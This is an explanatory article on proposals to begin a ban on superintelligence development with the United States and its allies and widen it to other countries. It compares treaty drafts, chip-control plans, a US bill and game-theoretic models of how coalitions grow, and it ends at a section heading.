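# Starting a superintelligence halt with a coalition of allies and widening it to the world

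## What does it mean to start a superintelligence halt with a coalition?

A superintelligence halt is a proposed ban on building AI that would far outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking. Some plans start with a limited group of states, typically the United States and its allies, and add others over time. The founders would use their control of things other states want, above all advanced computer chips, to get them to join. No government has adopted a halt of any kind, so the case for starting one this way rests on proposals, bills, models and comparisons with other agreements.

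Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, means AI that greatly exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Researchers usually distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most of these tasks about as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice.

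AI systems already do much of the engineering behind new AI systems, and if each generation speeds up work on the next, ability could climb very fast in an "intelligence explosion". Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China to get there. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, because each side would struggle to judge the other's strength and would fear a sudden shift in it. And people might lose control of their future to agents much cleverer than they are. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third is new and threatens the winner as well as the loser, which is why some researchers and politicians want the work stopped altogether. Rendall and colleagues recommend a more limited response, in which the United States puts safety first, alone and with others, and avoids provoking a race.

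One reason to doubt the case for a halt is that, according to sceptics of the intelligence explosion, procurement and production would slow down even brilliant ideas. A halt could also do harm. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls preventing technological progress historically one of the worst possible bets, and points out that a long delay leaves the world exposed to dangers that AI might help with, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He favours slowing AI down anyway, because he thinks the present course could end in extinction or oligarchy within a few years.

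### What a halt would stop, and why chips are the handle

A halt regime is a set of rules, with checks and penalties, that stops work towards superintelligence while allowing existing AI, such as chatbots already on sale, and narrow AI, such as weather models and software that analyzes medical scans. It affects frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and especially their successors. Developers train such a model by running many thousands of chips for weeks or months, using huge quantities of data to adjust its internal numbers until the output improves. A halt would forbid training runs above a certain size. Stricter versions would also forbid some research, chiefly into methods that get more capability from the same chips.

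A regulator can measure the size of a training run. The field measures computing power, or "compute", in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. The total for a run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds the run lasts. For example, a hypothetical run on 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second for 100 days, uses about 8.6 × 10^26 operations. A cap on the total therefore limits some combination of chips and time, and an inspector can find and count chips. The abilities of a finished model are much harder to measure. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI, unlike planes or missiles, can't easily be counted, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong.

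AI chips also come from only a few firms. Astral Codex Ten lists Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers. Most of the chips already sold are in data centres that are hard to hide, because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Inspectors could use sales records to find most of the others.

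Checking would then require knowing where the chips are and what they are doing. Tracking their location is mostly bookkeeping and inspection. Finding out what they are doing needs monitoring equipment inside the data centres that can show an outsider what kind of work is under way without revealing everything else. Alexander thinks that equipment would take one to two years to get ready.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that the United States and China together could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Nobody has tried, so the figure is only as good as the group's reasoning about sales records and power use. But a small leak need not defeat the halt, because a cheat holding the remaining 1.5% would need about 18 years to finish the hypothetical run above. The group itself estimates that a hidden project would take somewhat more than a decade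 to reach an intelligence explosion.

That comfort depends on training methods not improving. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the operations, 18 years would shrink to less than two. Readers of the group's announcement argued over this point. One held that limits on giant data centres would not avert extinction by themselves, because researchers who can publish freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware. This reader wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge, modelled on the secrecy around radar and nuclear weapons. Someone on the scenario's side replied that gagging researchers would leave the public less able to judge the risks and the labs' safety claims. Another participant raised what looks like the harder problem: if secrecy worked and only Washington and Beijing had the efficient algorithm, each could run a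 superintelligence without the other knowing, and counting chips would no longer reveal it. The advocate of secrecy conceded that this would still be very bad, but defended the restrictions as a way to gain time.

Controlling chips is a good way to enforce a halt for now, but it is becoming less effective. For any plan that starts with a small coalition, chip controls will therefore weaken further while the coalition brings in the remaining states.

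### Three orders of joining

A plan for a worldwide halt has to specify who halts first. The broad options are nearly every country at once, the two leading powers, or whichever countries are willing.

A treaty-first halt would begin with nearly every state as a member, leaving few states outside to race ahead or resent being excluded. But reluctant governments would set the pace, and the United States is currently one of them. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. At the Security Council that same week, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested a way around such reluctance: begin with small rules that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems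 for governments to verify one another's promises, then a global alert system. This approach would keep every country in by asking for little at first. Amodei was not proposing a halt, and a halt reached this way would come late in the sequence, if at all.

A bargain-first halt would begin with the United States and China and bring in other countries afterwards. The fullest example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It presents its recommendation as a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

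Because each government expects the other to cheat, the deal proceeds in steps that each side can check for itself. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new chips, telling the few designers and factories to ship only to licensed customers and posting inspectors to make sure they do. They then locate all the existing chips, and finally move old and new chips into licensed data centres that each side may audit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek then keep training models, but under a limit on ability that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the limit, at the level of top human geniuses. Large numbers of AIs at that level then work in guarded data centres on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and the countries hold off on superintelligence until that work has succeeded.

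Other countries join later, as observers with little real vote. They accept the rules and receive data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander adds that their joining is not strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI and every important chip firm is in the United States, China or a tightly controlled client state. That assumes a lot about Taiwan, whose factories the whole scheme needs, and a plan that begins with allies agreeing to sign cannot make the same assumption.

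Plan A is a delay with a deadline, and the reasons for the deadline apply to halts in general. A cheat with hidden chips could use the delay to catch up, and technical progress will eventually make dangerous training possible on a university's computers. Alexander considers the biggest reason to be that agreements collapse. The START treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear arms lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine ended them, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Critics who want a longer delay have alternatives that the scenario's authors take seriously. One is a much longer stop that the scenario calls Plan S, which one author conceded in the discussion might even be better than Plan A. Another participant preferred to let algorithms improve and tightly restrict the supply of chips, which in many cases might gain 15 to 30 years.

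The opening move is less believable for the United States than for China. The scenario assumes a wise American president but is meant to show everyone else behaving as they really would. In it, China accepts because its leaders share many of the worries and because a country that is behind gains from an enforced tie. Rendall and colleagues offer some support for this, judging that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The United States would lose its lead in a tie, and in the story Washington gives it up only after a series of alarming AI advances has convinced it that events are out of control.

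A coalition-first halt starts without China's signature. A group of willing states accepts the ban, and the group grows as outsiders find that joining benefits them or that staying out hurts them. Proposals differ on who the founders are and what outsiders would face, but in all of them the members must persuade China, or any other non-member, to join. Control over chips, which in Plan A lets two suspicious partners check on each other, must therefore also serve as leverage, with members supplying chips to states that accept the halt and withholding them from states that refuse.

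The coalition's members give up their own work to keep anyone from building a superintelligence, so a single builder outside the coalition could defeat its purpose. But waiting until every possible builder has agreed may mean the halt never starts.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

Members of the US Congress have introduced bills that would stop superintelligence development, but none has become law. The White House opposes new rules. On the day Xi Jinping arrived at the White House for talks in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", claimed that China felt the same, and named the Justice Department as America's guardrail. A few days earlier, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) had concluded in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down, though they still had plenty to discuss.

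Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week for what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue between the two countries on AI. Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. At the summit, the two countries agreed to a standing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explains that the White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's report on the deal, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "AI" instead. The American title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the sense used here.

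Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using the channel. As of 17 November, with the next round of the dialogue due that month, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They agreed on some minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent gave one concrete point in an interview afterwards, saying that no major military operation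 should start without a human involved (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

None of this limits which AI models anyone may train. In the same interview, Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had again tightened China's access to advanced chips, extending the limits to data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power. Washington is thus already using chips as leverage over China, without offering a halt in return. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters lists tariffs as the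 unfinished business for that meeting.

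## Who has proposed a coalition, and what would members and outsiders face?

There does not seem to be a complete published plan for the United States and its allies to start a superintelligence halt. The parts of such a plan are spread across several proposals with different aims. The most detailed treaty text makes China a founding member. A plan for middle powers would start without any superpower. Two plans begin with the United States and its allies and use chips as leverage, but they would regulate frontier AI rather than halt it. A bill before Congress would ban superintelligence in the United States, but only one of its clauses deals with the rest of the world.

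### A treaty founded by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit whose researchers expect a superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025, its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a draft treaty of fifteen articles, each with precedents, mostly from nuclear and chemical arms control.

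The United States and China would make up the treaty's Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. Other countries could join the treaty and recommend amendments but would have no vote, though the Council might invite a few of them to its debates. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version from May 2026, says the Council may never grow beyond two members.

Scher and colleagues want China in from the start because they doubt the halt would last without it. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Both estimates are rough and based on how different countries' models compared in 2025. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how far the most advanced models were from superintelligence at that time.

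Each member would have to prevent any training run above 10^24 FLOP on its territory. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors inside the training facility, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 would cover further training of models that existed before the treaty. Many of those are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so a treaty could not recall them but could outlaw large improvements to them.

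These limits would immediately constrain AI developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Other treaty proposals are mostly looser. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared several and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, but crossing one usually leads to supervision, not a ban. One of those proposals does set a ban, at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 25 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

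Scher and colleagues set a low limit on training compute partly to leave room for better training methods, which have historically cut the operations needed for a given ability about threefold each year. If that went on for five years, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of that period. The draft agreement would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. They dislike this restriction but think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials could interview them, and whistleblowers could report secret work.

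The treaty would also require owners to register any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, within 120 days and put it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic pace they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster this size could therefore complete a run that should have had inspectors present, but could hardly finish a forbidden one.

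### What that treaty would do to outsiders

A state would join by accepting these duties, and in return it would mainly get access to AI chips. Members would normally get approval to sell AI chips to one another but not to outsiders. Even members could buy chipmaking equipment only if Washington and Beijing both agreed, because a state might otherwise join, build its own factories and leave.

Outsiders would also need the treaty body's permission to buy other advanced chips, which the draft defines as those made with a 28-nanometre process or finer. These include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, although the authors mention that members could deny them this access too.

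In a companion post on non-members, MIRI explains why outsiders would be a problem even if they never came near superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them. A member could secretly move forbidden research to an outsider's territory, and skilled researchers could emigrate there. Companies in non-member states could also undercut companies that pay to comply, and those companies would lobby their governments to stay out of the coalition. Small countries might hesitate most to join, since monitoring costs are large relative to their economies.

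MIRI's inducements address some of these worries. The founders would do the expensive early monitoring, richer members would share later costs and give technical help, and new members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes. The penalties start with a ban on importing AI services from non-member states, which would protect members' companies from cheaper competitors. Members would also deny outsiders chips and raw materials for the AI supply chain, impose sanctions on them, and sabotage prohibited research. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest.

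MIRI argues that outsiders could not get around the halt by making their own chips. They would have to match Nvidia and TSMC, and do so without the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines (which print the circuits), or the three Korean and American firms that dominate memory chips. MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art hardware if the United States, China and their close allies all joined. That may well be right, but it depends on China joining. China is trying to copy every step of this supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips, so an allied coalition without China would leave out the one country with a real chance of supplying itself.

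Article XII covers states that continue development despite the halt. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions or sanctions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centres by military force. That member would have to publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it could not use the intervention to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

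A single member could do all this on its own evidence. The Council would review the action, but because it works by consensus, the United States and China could presumably each block a finding against itself. The threshold for action is also lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because under the draft's definitions members would assume that any unauthorized training above the limits was an attempt to build one. An outsider that trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 could become a legitimate target, at least in the members' eyes.

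MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with countries seeking forbidden technology. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, which makes it an awkward example. They also count India, Pakistan and Israel among the states that acquired the bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The world has lived with those exceptions, but by MIRI's reasoning it could not live with even one exception to a superintelligence halt.

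A member could leave on 12 months' notice under Article XV, but it would have to spend that year removing or disabling all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still be subject to Article XII afterwards. The United States or China seems unlikely to dismantle its own data centres under the other's supervision, especially if it was leaving because it no longer trusted the other.

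Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how such a treaty might end, notes that proposals in the existing literature include both ordinary enforcement, through sanctions or the Security Council, and this kind of shared control. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have all signed, so it too does not model a halt among allies that China has not joined.

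### Why rivals might sign, and in what order

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the halt to wartime alliances between rivals. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Britain and the United States allied with the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. In the post's scenario, one of two governments is fairly convinced that any superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Fear would then lead them to cooperate even though they don't trust each other.

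MIRI prefers this comparison over one with nuclear nonproliferation, which lets some states keep a weapon while stopping others from getting it. The halt would keep the technology from everyone, including superpowers. MIRI also thinks some governments and companies want superintelligence too badly to be deterred, so members would have to make it impossible to build.

The post concedes that critics could call the threat unclear, or say it is not really external or defeatable. Its examples also suggest that a coalition could be hard to sustain. Persia and Japan had invaded, so the allies could see their enemy, but a successful halt might leave no comparable threat visible for decades. MIRI acknowledges that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and the Chinese civil war resumed soon after Japan's defeat.

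Appendix C of the draft treaty describes a gradual route, as an illustration and not a recommendation. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They, and possibly some like-minded countries, would begin tracking chips. Next, they would open secure channels between senior officials, give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and announce large training runs in advance.

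They would not negotiate the training ban or test the inspections until the third stage, when other countries would also make their own commitments. The treaty would come fourth. The remaining stages would use the time gained to work out how to build superintelligence safely and, eventually, to build it.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles one item in the second stage. As far as is publicly known, the yearly accounts and advance notices have not followed. America's allies have only a small part in these early stages. An allied halt would have to reverse the order of the stages, with the allies accepting the training ban before China had agreed even to the disclosures.

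### Middle powers acting without a superpower

Countries such as Germany, Brazil or South Korea would have no initial seat on MIRI's Council. A user of the forum LessWrong, eva b, has presented a plan for them, written with others. The plan starts from the premise that such countries can neither win a race to superintelligence nor make the superpowers stop. They may end up allying with one superpower and hoping that it respects their sovereignty after it wins. eva b and the co-authors call this bet the "Vassal's Wager". Because it also does nothing about the risk of extinction, they think most middle powers would do better to band together against anyone building superintelligence.

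Their treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a country that signed would only be stating publicly that it was willing to take part. No member would have to make large sacrifices or antagonize a superpower while the group was still too weak to achieve anything.

The population condition would be hard for rich countries to meet on their own. The European Union and Britain together produce roughly a fifth of world output at market prices but have about 6% of the world's people. Adding Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia brings the population share to about 9%. The treaty would therefore need India, or several other populous developing countries. Neither condition involves chips, so the treaty could come into force without the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea, whose companies would give the coalition much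 of its leverage.

The proposal borrows MIRI's articles for inspections and adds pressure on countries outside the coalition. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services, a tool that also appears in proposals for "jurisdictional certification" of countries' AI rules. If a country went on to more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, treating the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack.

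The treaty would set out in advance which research triggers which penalty, and all members would impose it together. Outsiders would know exactly what would be penalized, and any retaliation would fall on the whole group, so no member would face a superpower alone. Under MIRI's Article XII, by contrast, a single state could decide to act, and the choice of measure would depend on circumstances.

The authors hope that each new member would increase the losses from staying out, until a superpower saw that it could weaken its rival by joining. They admit that the plan depends on timing, because a government that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and even complete isolation might not stop it. The plan is a halt that begins with a coalition, but the United States would be outside it. America's own allies might well impose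 the first sanctions on American companies.

### Allied chip plans that would regulate AI

Plans from 2024 put the United States and its allies at the centre. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered the world civilian nuclear technology under international control. The plan relies on the strong position of the United States and its allies in Europe and Asia, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

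Members would regulate frontier AI at home under common safety standards, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from undermining either effort. The benefits might include subsidized access to AI models, computing capacity, or cash, and O'Keefe wants the receiving countries to help design them. Non-members would face export controls on chips, and perhaps on cloud computing and the parameters of dangerous models. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

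The standards would apply only to models with dangerous abilities, and even those could be sold with adequate safeguards. O'Keefe points out two weaknesses that a halt would share. A country might collect its chips and model parameters and then defect, so generous benefits could make the agreement less stable. Governments might also be lenient with their own national AI projects. He leaves open whether only democracies could join.

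Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more exact version of the chip rule, called the Secure Chips Agreement. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects nuclear plants, would set safeguards for frontier AI and check that countries followed them. Only countries that passed could import large quantities of the best AI chips, and those that failed could try again later. Belfield notes that these chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips, so the rule, which is much narrower than MIRI's draft, would leave most of the electronics trade alone.

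Belfield's preparations would come in stages. Companies would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its movements in a registry, which could begin with reports from six firms. Auditors would then check suppliers, and manufacturers would build security features into the chips. Governments would withhold chips from non-participants only in the last stage. The same stages could serve a halt equally well.

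Belfield thinks an agency of American allies that excludes China is more likely than one that includes it. Unlike existing export controls, the scheme could offer Beijing a way to regain access by meeting verifiable conditions. He also lists objections. The rule would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries and divide the world into countries that are allowed the technology and countries that are not, and big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

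Neither plan is a halt. Belfield's paper even proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies jointly train frontier models, possibly using 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4 by 2030. A country that complied could take part in frontier development. Under a halt, it would get chips only for running existing models and building narrow ones, so it would gain less from complying.

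### An American ban, with the world to follow

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a more radical measure, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 3 September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar as co-sponsor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules and begun reviewing models. An individual who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty".

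Their definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would therefore apply to what researchers usually call AGI, as well as to systems far more capable than people.

The only international commitment would make it American policy to pursue international agreements, allied coordination and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The official summary does not specify which allies would take part, what they would have to accept, or how an outsider could qualify for chips. Sanders had come closer to an entry condition in March with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would tie exports of advanced chips to the buyer country's AI laws.

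The September bill would halt American work without waiting for anyone else. If Scher and colleagues are right about the six months, its supporters would have very little time to turn that commitment into a coalition.

Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, recommends the same order. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban. The United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and adopt a policy of preventing it abroad, then build an agreement with other countries. Each member would enforce the ban on its own territory. If an outsider tried to build a superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation.

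Miotti notes that Western countries and like-minded democracies control the narrow supply chain for advanced chips. He treats competition with China as an obstacle but does not require China to sign first. His short essay comes closest to proposing a halt begun by the United States and its allies, but it sets no training limit, entry test or rule for leaving. He reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the extinction risk and called for binding limits on superintelligence. This suggests some support in allied countries, but lawmakers cannot commit their governments to a coalition.

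### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Founders | Entry condition | Members' duties | Inducements | Penalties for outsiders | Distance from an allied halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | United States and China | Accept the training limits and inspections | No training above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed from 10^22; register chips; restrict research | Chips, monitored computing, technical help | No chips; import bans; sanctions; force as a last resort | A halt, but China must be a founder |
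| Middle-powers treaty (eva b) | Any willing states; in force at 20% of world GDP and population | Accept a verification system such as MIRI's | Halt dangerous research; impose penalties together | Trade with members; shared protection from retaliation | Export and import limits, rising to full economic isolation | A halt, but with no superpower assumed |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | United States and democratic allies | Accept all three commitments | Regulate frontier AI; share benefits; control exports | Access to models, computing capacity, perhaps cash | Loss of chips and possibly cloud computing | The right founders, but no halt |
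| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | United States and allies | Pass an international agency's checks | Apply safeguards; track advanced chips | Large imports of the best AI chips | No large imports of those chips | The right founders, but no halt |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | United States alone at first | None specified | A ban in American law; no duties specified for allies | None specified | Export controls and other unspecified policies | A halt, with the coalition still to be designed |
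| Treaty essay (Miotti) | United States, then other countries | Ban superintelligence at home | Enforce the ban; help deter outsiders | None specified beyond common safety | Export controls, sanctions, intelligence cooperation | Closest in order, but only a sketch |

An allied halt could combine Miotti's order of events, Belfield's chip registry and some version of MIRI's training limits, but it would still need terms for China. MIRI's draft gives China a veto from the first day and its own inspectors in foreign data centres. None of the plans that begin with the United States specifies what vote or inspection rights China would receive if it joined later. Without such terms, China would be accepting limits on a crucial technology under rules that its main rival had written and would continue to interpret.

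## Why would an outsider join, and when does a coalition grow?

A government outside the halt would join if it expected to be better off as a member. Economists have studied this choice for about thirty years, mostly for pollution treaties. No court or police force can make a sovereign state sign a treaty, so the state has to gain by signing.

The usual obstacle to a coalition's growth is free-riding. A country breathes cleaner air when its neighbours cut their pollution, whether or not it cuts its own. A halt would create the same temptation, because an outsider would be safer once the most advanced developers had stopped, without giving up anything itself.

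Economists call a coalition stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces this test to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. A cartel has the same weakness as a treaty, since a firm that stays outside benefits from the high price without cutting its own output.

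### Why voluntary agreements stay small

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two models of treaties that no third party can enforce. In both, agreements achieve little when cooperation would be worth the most. Later models of this kind mostly produce similar results. Grabisch and colleagues report that, without extra incentives, the stable coalition typically has two or three members.

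Suppose each unit of pollution a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs that country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gained. Each member of a coalition of k countries cuts k units, because the coalition counts the benefit to all its members.

In a coalition of ten, each member bears a cost of 50. A country that leaves goes back to cutting one unit at a cost of 0.5, so it saves 49.5. The other nine reduce their cuts to nine units each, and total cuts fall by 18. The leaver loses 18 as a result, for a net gain of 31.5. In a coalition of three, a leaver saves 4 and loses 4, so nobody gains by leaving. Three is the largest stable size whether the world has ten countries or two hundred. Members of larger coalitions have to cut more, so each saves more by leaving.

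Repeated dealings help less than one might hope. Members could threaten to abandon the whole agreement if anyone cheated, but after someone cheated they would all do better to resume cooperating, and the cheat knows this. A chapter published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, applies Barrett's repeated version of the game to rich countries that pay poorer ones to protect wild species. With one set of costs and benefits, 71 countries could sustain full cooperation, but a group of twenty would gain only 0.02 units from it. With another set, the group would gain 182 units, but only three countries could sustain full cooperation.

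If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks, the gains from cooperating on a halt are about as large as they could be, which is a bad sign in these models. The small number of states that matter is more encouraging. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) shows that the number of countries a treaty can work with depends on the problem, so three can be too many for one treaty while two hundred are few enough for another. The FAO chapter concludes that an effective agreement can last, and do a lot of good, when only a few countries exploit the resource. Perhaps only a handful of states could build a superintelligence in the next few years, and most of the others would give up very little by promising not to.

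Some changes to the basic game produce larger coalitions. Grabisch and colleagues let countries join or leave one at a time and found that charging those that leave can enlarge the stable group. The MIRI draft's requirement that a departing state first dismantle its large chip clusters would work as such a charge, though it might also lead a cautious government to refuse to sign. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, found that a small coalition can grow large over time if its members cooperate only partially. In their model, broad, shallow agreements leave everyone better off than narrow, deep ones but do not last as long. Amodei's proposal to start with small rules that everyone could accept resembles the broad, shallow kind, while a ban on superintelligence among allies would be narrow and deep.

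### The climate club

The standard remedy in economics is to make staying out expensive. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) describes a hypothetical group of countries that each charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a flat tariff on all imports from countries that don't. The tariff is the same however much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to get countries to join.

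Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions, using 2011 data on output, emissions and trade. He combined four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10%, giving 44 possible clubs. For each club, a computer search started with some set of members and repeatedly let random groups of regions join or leave if every region in the group gained. This is a harder test of stability than checking whether any single country would switch. In 38 of the 44 clubs, the search reached a membership that no group would change.

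In Nordhaus's model, no region joined a climate club without a tariff on nonmembers. With a carbon price of $25 or less, a tariff of about 2% brought in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff let the club achieve at least 90% of the possible gains from cooperation, though two regions still stayed out at 6%. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring in every region. When Nordhaus started the model from the original members of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty without trade penalties, the coalition collapsed every time.

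His example of the American decision, in which the carbon price is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined, shows how strong the incentive can be. Without a tariff, joining would cost the United States a net $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff, the United States would gain $44.1 billion by joining, partly by escaping the tariff and partly by charging it to the remaining outsiders.

The result for a $100 carbon price seems the most relevant to a halt. Each member's penalty on outsiders stays the same whatever the club demands, so a more demanding club attracts fewer members, and the total penalty then shrinks because fewer countries impose it. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance would give up much more by joining a halt than a country does by accepting a $100 carbon price.

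A halt also differs from a small tariff, which benefits the country that charges it. In the model, the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a 2% tariff even as the club's only member. The founders of a halt would start by giving up their own frontier training and some of their chip sales, and would benefit only if others followed.

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, because the club's treaty would come with changes to trade law that forbid retaliation. China has retaliated against American trade measures before, and it would hardly feel bound by a law written for a club it had declined to join. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a climate treaty has to enforce both joining and compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may not be credible or legitimate.

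Nordhaus also warns against letting members bargain freely over how to share the gains. If three regions split 300 units equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and some pair could overturn any new split in the same way. A coalition that promises its members chips, cash or access to AI models would have to set the shares by a fixed rule, or the members could keep reopening the deal.

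Nobody has built a climate club, so these figures show what could happen if governments behaved like the ones in the model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a related arrangement for AI, in which democracies would admit AI services to their markets only after safety checks.

### Treaties that cut off trade with outsiders

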